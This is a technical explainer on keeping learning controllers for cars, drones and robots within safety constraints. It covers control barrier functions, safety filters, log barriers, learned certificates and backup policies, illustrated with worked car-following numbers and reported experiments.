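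One proposed measure of how far a set is from being invariant is the control the machine would need at the boundary divided by the control it has available. With the car 54 metres from the obstacle, this ratio is 16.7/8, so the car would need about 2.1 times the braking it has. To make the set invariant, the designer could fit brakes a little over twice as strong or shrink the set.

A state with a higher value of $h$ isn't necessarily safer. Lin and colleagues prove that one can change the values of $h$ at any finite number of points inside the set and still have a valid barrier function for the same set. If designers add $h$ to the reward to encourage caution, the policy might therefore receive more reward for being nearer the boundary.

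### Several conditions at once

A real car has to meet many conditions at once, and it may be able to meet each one alone but not all of them together. If the gap in front requires an acceleration of −1.67 or less, and a lorry close behind requires −1 or more, no acceleration meets both conditions. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) warns that testing several barrier functions of a common kind separately doesn't show that a machine can satisfy them all at once.

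Road conditions can create a similar conflict. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, consider a car whose left wheels are on dry road and whose right wheels are on ice. Braking each wheel as hard as its surface allows gives the most stopping force but twists the car and may spin it. Braking both sides equally avoids the twist but lengthens the stopping distance. Their controller allows some rotation but limits it, so the car can brake harder on the dry side. To ensure that an acceptable action always exists, they build the invariant set around a backup policy. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes the same approach, in which the computer constructs the set while the machine runs.

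### Slack variables

When no action meets the condition, the quadratic program has no solution, but the software still has to send some command to the brakes. The usual answer is a *slack variable*, a number ε that measures by how much the filter may miss the condition. Cheng and colleagues relax the discrete condition to

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(s_t) - \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \ge 0$$

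and add a very large penalty on ε, such as $10^{12}$ per unit, to the quantity that the program minimizes. The program then uses slack only when it has no alternative, and as little as possible.

For the stationary obstacle, the filter would apply full braking at 8 metres per second squared. This is the best action available, but $h$ still falls at 15.6 metres per second and the car still crashes. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states more generally that slack keeps the program solvable but does not ensure that the resulting action is safe.

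Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the slack never exceeds some maximum ε, the system stays in a larger set, where $h \ge -\varepsilon/\eta$. This is useful when the slack is small. With η = 0.05, a slack of 0.1 metres per step means that the gap may be up to 2 metres too short. But the car approaching the obstacle needs about 1.5 metres of slack in its first tenth of a second, which would allow a gap up to 30 metres too short. Even this guarantee would hold only if no state in the larger set needed more than 1.5 metres of slack.

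Whether the safety constraint stays hard depends on which condition the slack relaxes. In their cruise controller, Ames and colleagues apply the slack to the driver's chosen speed and keep the distance condition strict, so the car slows down when it must to keep its distance. Cheng and colleagues apply it to the safety condition itself, which is therefore a hard constraint only while the slack is zero.

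### A robot arm whose motors set torque

The filter works in the car-following example because $h$ contains the car's speed, which the acceleration changes directly. If $h$ were the simpler choice from the first section, the gap minus 5 metres, its rate of change would be $v_l - v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration. The current action couldn't influence either of the numbers the filter compares, so the filter would have to accept every action or none.

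Robot arms have the same problem. Suppose a joint must not turn past a certain angle, and let $h$ be the angle that remains. The first derivative of $h$ depends on the joint's speed, and the motor's torque sets how quickly that speed changes. The torque therefore appears only in the second derivative of $h$. The number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the action (here, the torque) appears is called the *relative degree* of $h$. It is two for the joint and one for the function $D - 1.8v$.

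The solution is to apply the barrier condition twice. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues describe a family of such constructions called exponential control barrier functions. For the joint, the ordinary condition with α = 4 is $\dot h \ge -4h$, where a dot stands for the rate of change. Define a new function from it,

$$\nu = \dot h + 4h$$

which is zero or more exactly when the ordinary condition holds. Its rate of change contains the torque, so the filter can impose the barrier condition on ν. Written out, $\dot\nu \ge -4\nu$ becomes

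$$\ddot h + 8\dot h + 16h \ge 0$$

Suppose the joint is 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from its limit and turning towards it at 1 radian per second. The condition requires the joint to decelerate at a rate of at least $8 - 6.4 = 1.6$ radians per second squared. If the arm's moment of inertia about the joint is 2 kg m² and nothing else acts on it, the motor has to apply at least 3.2 newton-metres against the motion.

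The guarantee holds only if ν is also zero or more at the start. With 0.2 radians left and the same speed, ν is −0.2, which means the joint is already approaching its limit too fast. Weak motors cause the same problem as weak brakes. A motor that can slow this joint by only 1 radian per second squared needs 0.5 radians to stop it, which is more than the 0.4 available. Ames and colleagues caution in the 2016 paper that their construction for higher relative degrees may fail once the actions have limits.

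This complication is common because most safety constraints on robots concern positions. The 2019 overview includes a simulated two-legged robot that crosses a row of stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres would make it fall. Two barrier functions of relative degree two keep the swinging foot inside one imaginary circle and outside another, so it lands on the stone. Yang and colleagues use a simpler model of their humanoid, in which the action is a velocity. Position constraints then have relative degree one, as long as the rest of the robot's control system delivers the commanded velocity.

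### Other safety filters

Barrier functions are one of several ways to build a safety filter. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides every such filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed command and a mechanism that replaces it if necessary. The main alternatives differ in how much they calculate in advance and how much while the machine is running.

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Done at each step | Main difficulty |
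|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | a function $h$ with an invariant safe set | solve a small program for the closest permitted action | finding a valid $h$ |
| Reachability analysis | a map of all states from which failure is avoidable | look up the state and take over at the edge | the map grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Predictive safety filter | a model and a set of safe final states | search for a safe plan that begins with the proposed action | computing time |
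| Discrete shield | a finite model and a list of permitted actions for each state | look up the action and block it if it isn't on the list | dividing a continuous world into a finite number of states |

*Reachability analysis* works backwards from failure to find every state from which the machine can still avoid it. For the car, it would compute the 69-metre limit without a hand-derived formula. The policy can take any action inside this region, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. However, the grid needed for the calculation grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's three variables (the gap and two speeds) require a million points, but a drone with twelve variables would require $10^{24}$. Approximations take less computation, but *Physical AI* notes that they may weaken the guarantee. Some engineers use reachability analysis to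 improve a rough barrier function.

A *predictive safety filter* looks several steps ahead and accepts an action only if, according to the model, a safe sequence of further actions would remain available. This can make up for an $h$ that doesn't account for the brakes, because the filter would reject driving any closer once no safe plan could follow. But Squires and colleagues point out that for machines with nonlinear dynamics, the amount of computation becomes prohibitive as the filter looks further ahead.

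Some filters reduce this computation by simulating only one backup policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of them by the states in which each leaves the learned policy's action unchanged. A barrier condition can also constrain every step of a longer plan. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) take this approach in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They learn the barrier from data and derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

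*Discrete shields* work well for choices from a short list, such as whether to change lanes, and for rules about the order of events, such as stopping before entering a junction. They work less well for continuous actions such as acceleration or torque. If the designer divides the possible speeds and distances coarsely, the shield has to block many harmless actions to be sure of blocking the dangerous ones. A finer division requires enormous tables, as reachability analysis does.

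## How can a system learn without breaking the constraint?

A safety filter needs a barrier function that describes an invariant set and a model of how the machine moves. An engineer can write down both for the car-following example. A system that learns on a real machine often starts with only a rough model, and sometimes with no barrier function. The filter also interferes with learning, because the machine may carry out a different action from the one the policy proposed.

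The main methods differ in what the designer has to supply before learning starts, and in how much they promise in return.

| Method | Needed beforehand | What stays within the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a model that improves from data | a rough model and a valid barrier function | every step | probabilistic |
| Log barrier on policy updates | a policy that already meets the limit | the average cost of each policy | probabilistic |
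| Barrier certificate learned during training | a safe starting policy and a definition of the unsafe states | every step | none, only observed results |
| Backup barrier function | an exact model and a small invariant set | every step | certain if the model is right |

### Learning with a rough model

RL-CBF, the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2019, combines a learned policy, a filter and a statistical model of the errors in the engineer's equations. It describes the machine's next state as

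$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the engineer's model and $d$ is everything that model leaves out, such as friction. After each step, the computer subtracts the state it predicted from the state it observed, and the difference is a measurement of $d$.

A *Gaussian process* uses these measurements to predict the error in states the machine hasn't visited. For each state, it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near states with plenty of data and large far from them. The filter then assumes the worst error within $k$ standard deviations of the estimate. With $k = 2$, that range contains the true error with a probability of about 95%.

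Suppose the margin is 4 metres and η is 0.05, so the next margin must be at least 3.8 metres. The model predicts that an action will leave 3.9 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The filter subtracts two standard deviations, which gives 3.7 metres, and rejects the action. After more data reduces the standard deviation to 0.04 metres, the same calculation gives 3.82 metres and the filter accepts the action. The filter therefore allows more actions as the model improves.

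Cheng and colleagues prove that, whatever the learning algorithm does, the machine stays in the safe set with probability $1 - \delta$ as long as the filter never needs slack. But the 95% in the example covers only one prediction, so a designer who wants 95% for a whole run needs a larger $k$. The proof also assumes the designer already has a valid invariant set, which Cheng and colleagues admit is hard to compute.

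RL-CBF also adds the filter's earlier corrections to the policy's new proposals, so that each update starts from what the car actually did. If the policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update starts from the detour. In a simpler design, the filter still corrects each action, but the algorithm keeps updating the policy around its original proposal.

In the car-following example, with a gap of 40 metres, the policy proposed an acceleration of +1 and the filter changed it to −1.67, a correction of −2.67. In the next round, the algorithm adds −2.67 to whatever the policy proposes in that state. If the policy hasn't changed, the result is −1.67, so exploration takes place around an action that is already safe. Recomputing all past corrections would require storing every earlier policy, so a second neural network learns the sum of the corrections instead.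 With this approximation, one of Cheng and colleagues' proofs about performance no longer applies, but the safety guarantee still holds because the filter checks the final action.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor had to balance a pendulum upright without letting it tilt more than 1 radian (57 degrees). The engineer's model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, left the safe region by a wide margin during training. With the filter, neither ever left it. Under the first policy, the filter had to hold the pendulum at the edge of the safe region, but by the end of training it no longer had to intervene. However, the motor could supply 15 newton-metres of torque, and holding the pendulum still at its limit takes only about 4, so the filter had plenty of spare torque to make up for a poor model.

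The other task was a chain of five cars on a straight road, in which the fourth car learned to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforced a gap of at least 2 metres, while the reward discouraged gaps below 3 metres. The car's model omitted the car's own drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and random noise disturbed every car's acceleration. The car never violated the constraint with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good policy for this task, with or without the filter, yet the filtered version still kept the required gap, so safety didn't depend on the learning going well. The car had a large advantage over a real one because it received the position, speed and acceleration of every other car by radio.

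### Log barriers and the average cost

A log barrier restricts how training may change the policy and leaves individual actions alone. *IPO* (2019), short for interior-point policy optimization, applies it to the expected-cost constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$. The algorithm maximizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{1}{t}\,\log\big(d - J_c(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights of the policy's neural network, $L$ is the objective of an ordinary learning algorithm, and $t$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. As the expected cost approaches $d$, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity.

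The table below shows the effect for $d = 1$ and $t = 20$. The last column is the slope of the barrier term, which is how much the objective falls for each extra unit of cost.

| Expected cost | Remaining margin | Barrier term | Loss per unit of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.35 | 50 |

The barrier term stays small even very close to the limit, but its slope grows quickly. If an extra unit of cost would bring 5 points of reward, the policy settles at a cost of 0.99, where any further gain in reward would be cancelled by the barrier term. With $t = 50$ it would settle at 0.996. A larger $t$ therefore lets the policy use more of the permitted cost, but a tiny step from where it settles changes the slope a great deal.

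An algorithm that uses a logarithmic barrier also has to limit its step size, because training changes the policy in discrete steps and a large step can land past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. *CSPO* (2026), which compares several algorithms of this kind, describes the barrier as preventing updates from crossing the limit, but that would be true only if the policy changed continuously.

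Suppose the expected cost can change by at most 2 for each unit by which the weights change. If the cost is 0.1 below its limit, a step shorter than 0.05 can't reach the limit. If the algorithm recalculates this length before each update and steps at most half as far, at least half the original margin is left after one update and at least a quarter after two, so the margin never runs out. The barrier condition in discrete time uses the same reasoning to keep a car, rather than a policy, from crossing a boundary.

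The algorithm doesn't know the exact expected cost and has to estimate it from runs, which makes its measurements noisy. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) proves that a log-barrier method can handle this noise. The method starts from a safe point, improves on it step by step, and satisfies the constraints throughout with high probability. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes LB-SGD, a later algorithm by Usmanova and colleagues that needs no explicit model of the constraints. Its guarantee depends on a safe start, adaptive step sizes and rules for how many measurements to take.

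An algorithm may need many runs to check that a policy satisfies the constraint, especially if the policy's expected cost is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a policy crashes in 18 runs out of 100, at a cost of 5 per crash. Its expected cost is 0.9, and the cost per run has a standard deviation of about 2. To estimate the expected cost with a typical error of 0.05, half the remaining margin, the algorithm needs about 1,600 runs. If the expected cost were 0.99, the margin would be a tenth as large and the algorithm would need about 160,000 runs.

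The starting policy has to be below the limit because the logarithm is undefined at or above it. For the car, a slow hand-written controller that keeps a long gap might work. A designer without such a policy must first get one by another method.

Even if every update works as intended, the result is not a hard constraint. The policy in the example is well inside the barrier, yet it crashes in 18% of its runs. Setting $d = 0$ doesn't work, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so none can start inside the barrier. A small $d$, such as 0.01, would make violations rarer, but it would also shrink the margins, which would then take more data to measure.

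### Learning the barrier during training

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) addresses the case where nobody can write down a barrier function or a model. Its algorithm, CRABS, starts with only a definition of the unsafe states and a safe policy that may achieve nothing useful. It then learns a better policy, a model of the machine and a *barrier certificate* together. The certificate is weaker than a control barrier function because it only shows that one particular policy keeps the machine in an invariant set.

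The certificate $h$ has to meet three conditions. It must be zero or more in the starting state $s_0$ and negative in every unsafe state, and from any state where it is zero or more, the policy must lead to another such state. Luo and Ma build the conditions on the starting state and the unsafe states into the formula itself:

$$h(s) = 1 - \log\big(1 + e^{\,f(s) - f(s_0)}\big) - B(s)$$

Here $f$ is a neural network, and $B$ is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. In the starting state the logarithm is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so $h$ is about 0.31. In an unsafe state $h$ is negative whatever the network outputs, because the logarithm is always positive.

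Training therefore only has to take care of the remaining condition, that the policy never leaves the set. A search procedure looks for counterexamples, which are states inside the set from which the policy would leave it according to the model. Training adjusts the network to remove the worst of them, and the search starts again. The whole algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The machine collects data using a noisy version of the certified policy. At each step the computer samples several actions and carries out one that should keep the machine inside the set. If none qualifies, it uses the certified policy's own action.
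2. Several neural networks learn from the data how the machine moves. The disagreement between them serves as a measure of uncertainty.
3. The algorithm learns a new certificate, with a penalty for giving up states that the old one covered.
4. It improves the policy's reward while keeping the policy within what the certificate allows.

A more accurate model rules out more of the possible next states, so the certified set tends to grow and the machine can explore further.

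Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks that involve balancing a pole, with two to four state variables. In three of them, the best policy operates close to the safety limit. For example, one task rewards the machine for swinging a pole as far as possible, but the pole must not pass 1.5 radians, just short of horizontal. CRABS had no violations in any of its four training runs per task. Methods that learn about danger from their own violations needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simple pendulum. On two tasks, an ordinary algorithm without constraints earned higher rewards than CRABS. A version of CRABS with a certificate that the researchers wrote by hand earned low rewards and had many violations, which suggests that their intuition about the invariant set was poor even for these small machines.

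They state that they don't offer a formal guarantee for the whole algorithm. The search can miss a counterexample, and all the networks can make the same mistake about a state absent from their training data. They observed no violations, but only in experiments on small problems. They expect larger machines to be harder, mainly because learning an accurate model of one takes far more data.

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, remove the model from the filter. They learn a score for each combination of state and action. With the signs changed so that positive means safe, the score satisfies

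$$Q(s,a) = \min\Big\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. It is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Take the car that is 54 metres from a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second and needs 56 metres to stop. If $h$ is simply the gap, every action scores about −2 or less, although the current gap is 54. A filter can reject actions by their score without predicting anything.

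Ordinary algorithms can learn this score because the equation closely resembles the one they use to learn about reward. But He and colleagues warn that the error in a score learned this way may be unbounded, which rules out a formal guarantee. They can prove safety if the system learns the score from an existing expert controller and the error stays below a known bound. They suggest collecting data by sampling states at random or on a grid. On a real car, that would include states just before a crash, so a designer would probably collect the data in a simulator.

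### Keeping a backup policy available

A *backup barrier function* replaces the formula for the invariant set with a simulation. The designer supplies a model, a backup policy and a small *base set* in which the machine can provably stay for ever. A backup policy is a fixed manoeuvre that the machine must always still be able to carry out. For the car it could be full braking, and the base set could consist of standing still at a safe distance. From the current state, the computer simulates $T$ seconds of the backup policy and calculates

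$$h_T(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0 \le t \le T} h(x_t),\ h_B(x_T)\Big\}$$

where $x_t$ is the simulated state after $t$ seconds and $h_B$ is zero or more in the base set. If the result is zero or more, the machine can reach the base set without a violation on the way.

The simulation automatically includes the car's braking distance, but $T$ must be long enough for the car to stop. Full braking from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 3.75 seconds. With $T = 3$ seconds, the car is still moving at 6 metres per second when the simulation ends, so the method would reject the state no matter how far away the obstacle was.

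The filter allows an action only if the backup policy stays available afterwards. Inside the invariant set, the backup policy's own action always passes this test, so the filter always has at least one action to allow and doesn't need slack.

A bad backup policy restricts what the machine can do but doesn't make it unsafe. If the backup brakes too gently, more states fail the test and the car has to keep a longer gap. Designers can therefore let a neural network learn the backup policy without having to trust the network. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) added a learned backup policy to two hand-designed ones for a simulated pendulum. The position with the highest reward lay outside the region that the hand-designed policies could cover, but after 100 training episodes the learned policy had extended the region to include it. The pendulum never violated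 the constraint during training, even in the early episodes when the network was still useless.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) applies the idea to larger machines. Its method, PS2-RL, has two phases. In Phase I, a network learns to bring the machine back to the base set. It receives a reward only when it first arrives there, and only if it has not violated the constraint on the way. The reward is $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $N$ is the number of steps taken, so it shrinks with every step. The network therefore learns to arrive safely, and then to arrive quickly. Once the machine is inside the base set, a simple linear controller takes over. Engineers have to prove only that this controller keeps the machine in the base set.

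In Phase II the backup policy no longer changes, and a separate policy learns the actual task. The last layer of its network is a safety filter called a projection layer, which replaces each proposed action with the nearest permitted one. The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the corrected action.

Yun and colleagues chose two simulated tasks in which the target path leaves the safe set. In one, the path swings 2.5 metres to each side of the centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres. In the other, a drone with ten state variables follows a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, but the ceiling is 3 metres. They trained each method ten times on the drone task and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 runs.

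| Method on the drone task | Runs without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter with an ordinary control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty in the reward | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Small penalty in the reward | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (expected-cost limit) | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

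The ordinary barrier function did poorly because of its relative degree. Thrust affects the drone's height more directly than rotation does, so the filter's condition contained only thrust, and the filter couldn't turn the drone away from the ceiling. The learned backup policy could use both thrust and rotation, and it recovered from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy.

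With the large penalty, the worst violation was only 4 millimetres, and there were none on the vehicle task. On this evidence alone, PS2-RL's advantages are that it tracks the path much better at the same level of safety and that its safety record doesn't depend on someone finding the right penalty. Training took about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most machines.

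The guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold, but they are strong. The model must be known and deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A car in traffic does not meet the first requirement, because no model can predict exactly what the driver ahead will do. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints that depend on cameras or other sensors, and hardware tests to future work.

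### What filtering does to the policy

When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer from the drone's policy after training, no run stayed safe. The policy had learned to rely on this filter, which isn't surprising because the task kept pulling the drone towards the ceiling. In RL-CBF's pendulum task, the filter no longer had to correct the policy by the end of training, but there the best position was also the safest. How much safety a policy learns from its filter probably depends on how much the task conflicts with the constraint, so a developer can't assume that the filter can be removed after training.

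When the filter was added only after training, the drone was safe in every run, but its tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when it had trained with the filter in place.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that filtering during training need not lower the best result a policy can reach, though many researchers have suspected that it must. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives only states and rewards, with no information about whether the filter changed an action. They also assume a *perfect filter*, which intervenes only when an action could take the machine out of the largest possible invariant set.

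The best safe policy never selects an action that a perfect filter would change, so its return is the same with or without the filter. Every filtered policy is safe, so none can have a higher return than the best safe policy. The highest return with the filter is therefore the highest return that any safe policy can achieve. Algorithms that would converge on an ordinary task also converge on the filtered one.

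Real filters are rarely perfect. A filter that enforces the half-speedometer rule forbids many gaps that an alert driver with good brakes could manage, and the theorem doesn't cover the reward lost by forbidding them. Oh and colleagues say that exact methods for computing the largest invariant set don't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, so for their experiments they trained neural networks to approximate it.

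The experiments used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium with its simulated "Car" robot. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a switch to a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could then stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. Another filter relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered algorithms had. With either filter, the final policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. On the task of circling quickly inside a walled square, the simulating filter also sped up learning considerably, probably because the robot spent less time driving into walls. The task suited this filter well because a stationary robot is safe in an empty arena, whereas a car stopped on a motorway isn't always safe.

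A designer can also put the filter inside the policy, as PS2-RL does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares this with keeping the filter outside the policy. It proves that the best achievable return is the same in both cases, but how the system learns to reach it can differ because of a problem called *action aliasing*.

At a gap of 40 metres, the car's filter turns proposals of 0, +1 and +3 into the same acceleration, −1.67. All three lead to the same next state and reward, so the data don't show that 0 is closer to being acceptable than +3. If the filter is part of the policy, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is always zero for these proposals, so the algorithm gets no indication of which way to change them. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm's estimate of future reward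 should be flat across the three proposals, which would also give it no direction. In practice, an estimate learned from limited data is never perfectly flat, and its errors can create a slope that the algorithm follows.

The experiments fit this explanation. Markgraf and colleagues used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, an algorithm that learns a single action for each state, putting the filter in the environment or in the policy worked about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, putting it in the environment worked clearly better, and some training runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With A2C, which learns a probability for each action, the two arrangements produce identical updates.

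The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance between the proposed and the corrected action:

$$\text{penalty} = w\,(a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{corrected}})^2$$

For the car, the penalty is now $21.8w$ for a proposal of +3, $7.1w$ for +1 and $2.8w$ for 0, so the algorithm can identify braking as the right direction. With such remedies, TD3 with the filter in the policy did at least as well on every task as TD3 with the filter in the environment and a penalty. But it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the computer has to differentiate through the filter at each update.

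This brings back the problem of choosing a weight. On the pendulum task, large values of $w$ made the results much worse when the filter was in the environment. On the obstacle task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced A2C's performance. Unlike a badly chosen collision penalty, a badly chosen weight here makes the car drive worse but doesn't make it crash, because the filter remains in place.

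## What have experiments on cars and robots shown?

RL-CBF's pendulum and PS2-RL's drone were simulated. Experiments on physical machines are rarer, and it is harder to tell what kept the machine safe. A robot may avoid every obstacle because a filter corrects its actions, because it has learned to avoid them, or because a person takes over when needed. Interpreting the results therefore requires knowing where the robot learned and whether a filter was still running during the test.

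### Full-size vehicles

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane. The policy started from random weights, received images from a single camera and explored only on the car. Its reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control. It learned the task in a few runs.

The safety driver acted as a filter, using judgement instead of a function $h$. But the policy could learn what to avoid only from the driver's interventions, so the car had to get into situations where the driver needed to step in. The method also requires one attentive person per car.

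*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes the opposite arrangement, a real automated truck with a barrier function and no learned policy. Repeated runs gave very similar results, but the truck's actual acceleration differed from what the controller commanded. The researchers modelled this difference as a disturbance and designed a more robust controller to handle it.

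The car-following example shows what such a difference can do. Suppose the filter commands −1.67 metres per second squared, but the brakes deliver only −1.17. With $h = D - 1.8v$, the margin changes by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 metres per second more than the filter calculated, in the wrong direction. If the brakes always fall short by up to this amount, the guarantee weakens from $h \ge 0$ to

$$h \ge -\frac{0.9}{\alpha} = -1.8 \text{ metres}$$

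for α = 0.5. The gap may then be up to 1.8 metres shorter than the rule requires. Control engineers call this weaker property *input-to-state safety*. It allows violations, but the size of the disturbance limits how large they can be.

In a detailed truck simulation in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), the vehicle ahead brakes from 15 metres per second to a standstill, at up to 8 metres per second squared. A truck whose barrier controller ignores disturbances avoids a crash, but $h$ becomes negative in the process, so the controller violates the hard constraint.

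### Simulated driving

Squires and colleagues combined a barrier with learning, but only in simulation. Their car earns reward for staying close to 70 miles per hour on a two-lane road, with another car ahead in each lane. Those cars choose a new target speed every few seconds and accelerate or brake as hard as they can to reach it. The learning car must stay on the road and obey the speed limit. It must also stay far enough back that, if the car in front brakes to a stop, it can avoid a collision by braking or by changing lanes when the other lane has room.

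When a proposed action is unsafe, the simplest version of their override brakes at a fixed rate and steers the car parallel to the road, rather than searching for the nearest safe action. This version and two more refined ones had no violations during training. The simple override earned about as much reward as the best algorithm without a barrier. The most refined version earned more, but each round of training took three times as long.

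On the same road, some algorithms that limit average cost learned to crash early. Each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and a crash ended the run. A car that drove straight off the road would have a cost of 1, while one that broke the speed limit for all 1,000 steps of a run would have a cost of 1,000. The unconstrained algorithm had fewer unsafe runs than any of these, because a crash also cut off its reward. It still ignored limits it could break without ending the run, such as the speed limit.

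The barrier's perfect record mainly confirms that the program works as proved, because the other cars in the simulation meet the proof's assumptions: they stay in their lanes, never reverse and never brake harder than a known limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can also fail in simulation, in this case with a drifting car. Drifting means deliberately sliding the rear tyres through a bend. Controlling such a slide could help a car on a slippery road. In the simulation, a learned planner sets how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's friction. A predictive safety filter corrects the planned turn, and a conventional controller then calculates the steering and the driving force.

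One of the filter's constraints is that the car must stay within 1.5 metres of the intended path. Early in training the filter made large corrections, yet runs still ended early because the car strayed more than 5 metres from the path. This may be partly because the filter's model has only two variables, the car's distance from the path and the error in its heading, and treats the speed and the angle of the slide as constant when it predicts the car's motion. The filter also doesn't require its plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe.

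Training with the filter still reduced the finished planner's average distance from the path by 26% and its average heading error by 42%, compared with training without it. Training took about 19 hours instead of 17. On three unfamiliar tracks, the typical distance from the path rose from 0.13 metres to between 0.26 and 0.39, well inside the limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could leave the filter out after enough training if computing time is short. That would be risky without a separate test, since PS2-RL's drone was never safe without its filter.

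Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use barrier functions without a filter. When many vehicles cross an intersection, which actions are safe for each vehicle depends on what the others do, and finding the safe combination closest to the actions they chose can take too much computation. Xu and Alrifaee instead penalize the chosen actions according to how far they fall short of the barrier condition.

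They tested this on simulated model cars with a wheelbase of 16 centimetres and a top speed of 1 metre per second. The cars share their positions by radio. In a 60-second test, the group scores 1 point for each car that reaches its exit and loses 1 for each collision, with a deduction for rough driving.

| Penalty based on | Best score | Average over all settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 8.5 | 7.2 |
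| Time to collision | 7.7 | −2.3 |
| Distance | 4.5 | −2.8 |

The barrier penalty's main advantage is that it works with almost any setting, which helps with the old problem of choosing penalties by hand. At its best setting, it does only slightly better than a well-chosen penalty on time to collision. It also doesn't impose a hard constraint. Leaving aside the deduction for rough driving, a score of 9 could mean nine exits and no collisions, or fifteen exits and six collisions. After a collision, the simulator puts the cars back at an entrance.

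### Running without the filter

CBF-RL, the method that Yang and colleagues developed for a humanoid robot, uses a filter during simulated training and leaves it out on the real machine. During training, the policy also receives an extra reward term:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(\dot h + \alpha h,\ 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u_\pi - u^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin would change under the proposed action $u_\pi$, $u^*$ is the corrected action, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the size of the correction. The first part is negative only if $u_\pi$ breaks the barrier condition. The rest is 0 when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections.

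In the car-following example, with a gap of 40 metres, a proposed acceleration of +1 misses the barrier condition by 4.8 metres per second, so the first part is −4.8 and the correction subtracts up to 1 more. A proposal of −1.67 incurs no penalty. The policy therefore learns to propose what the filter would have done, even though the filter already prevents the accident.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient in a simple simulated task, where a disc-shaped robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

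| Trained with | Success with filter running | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

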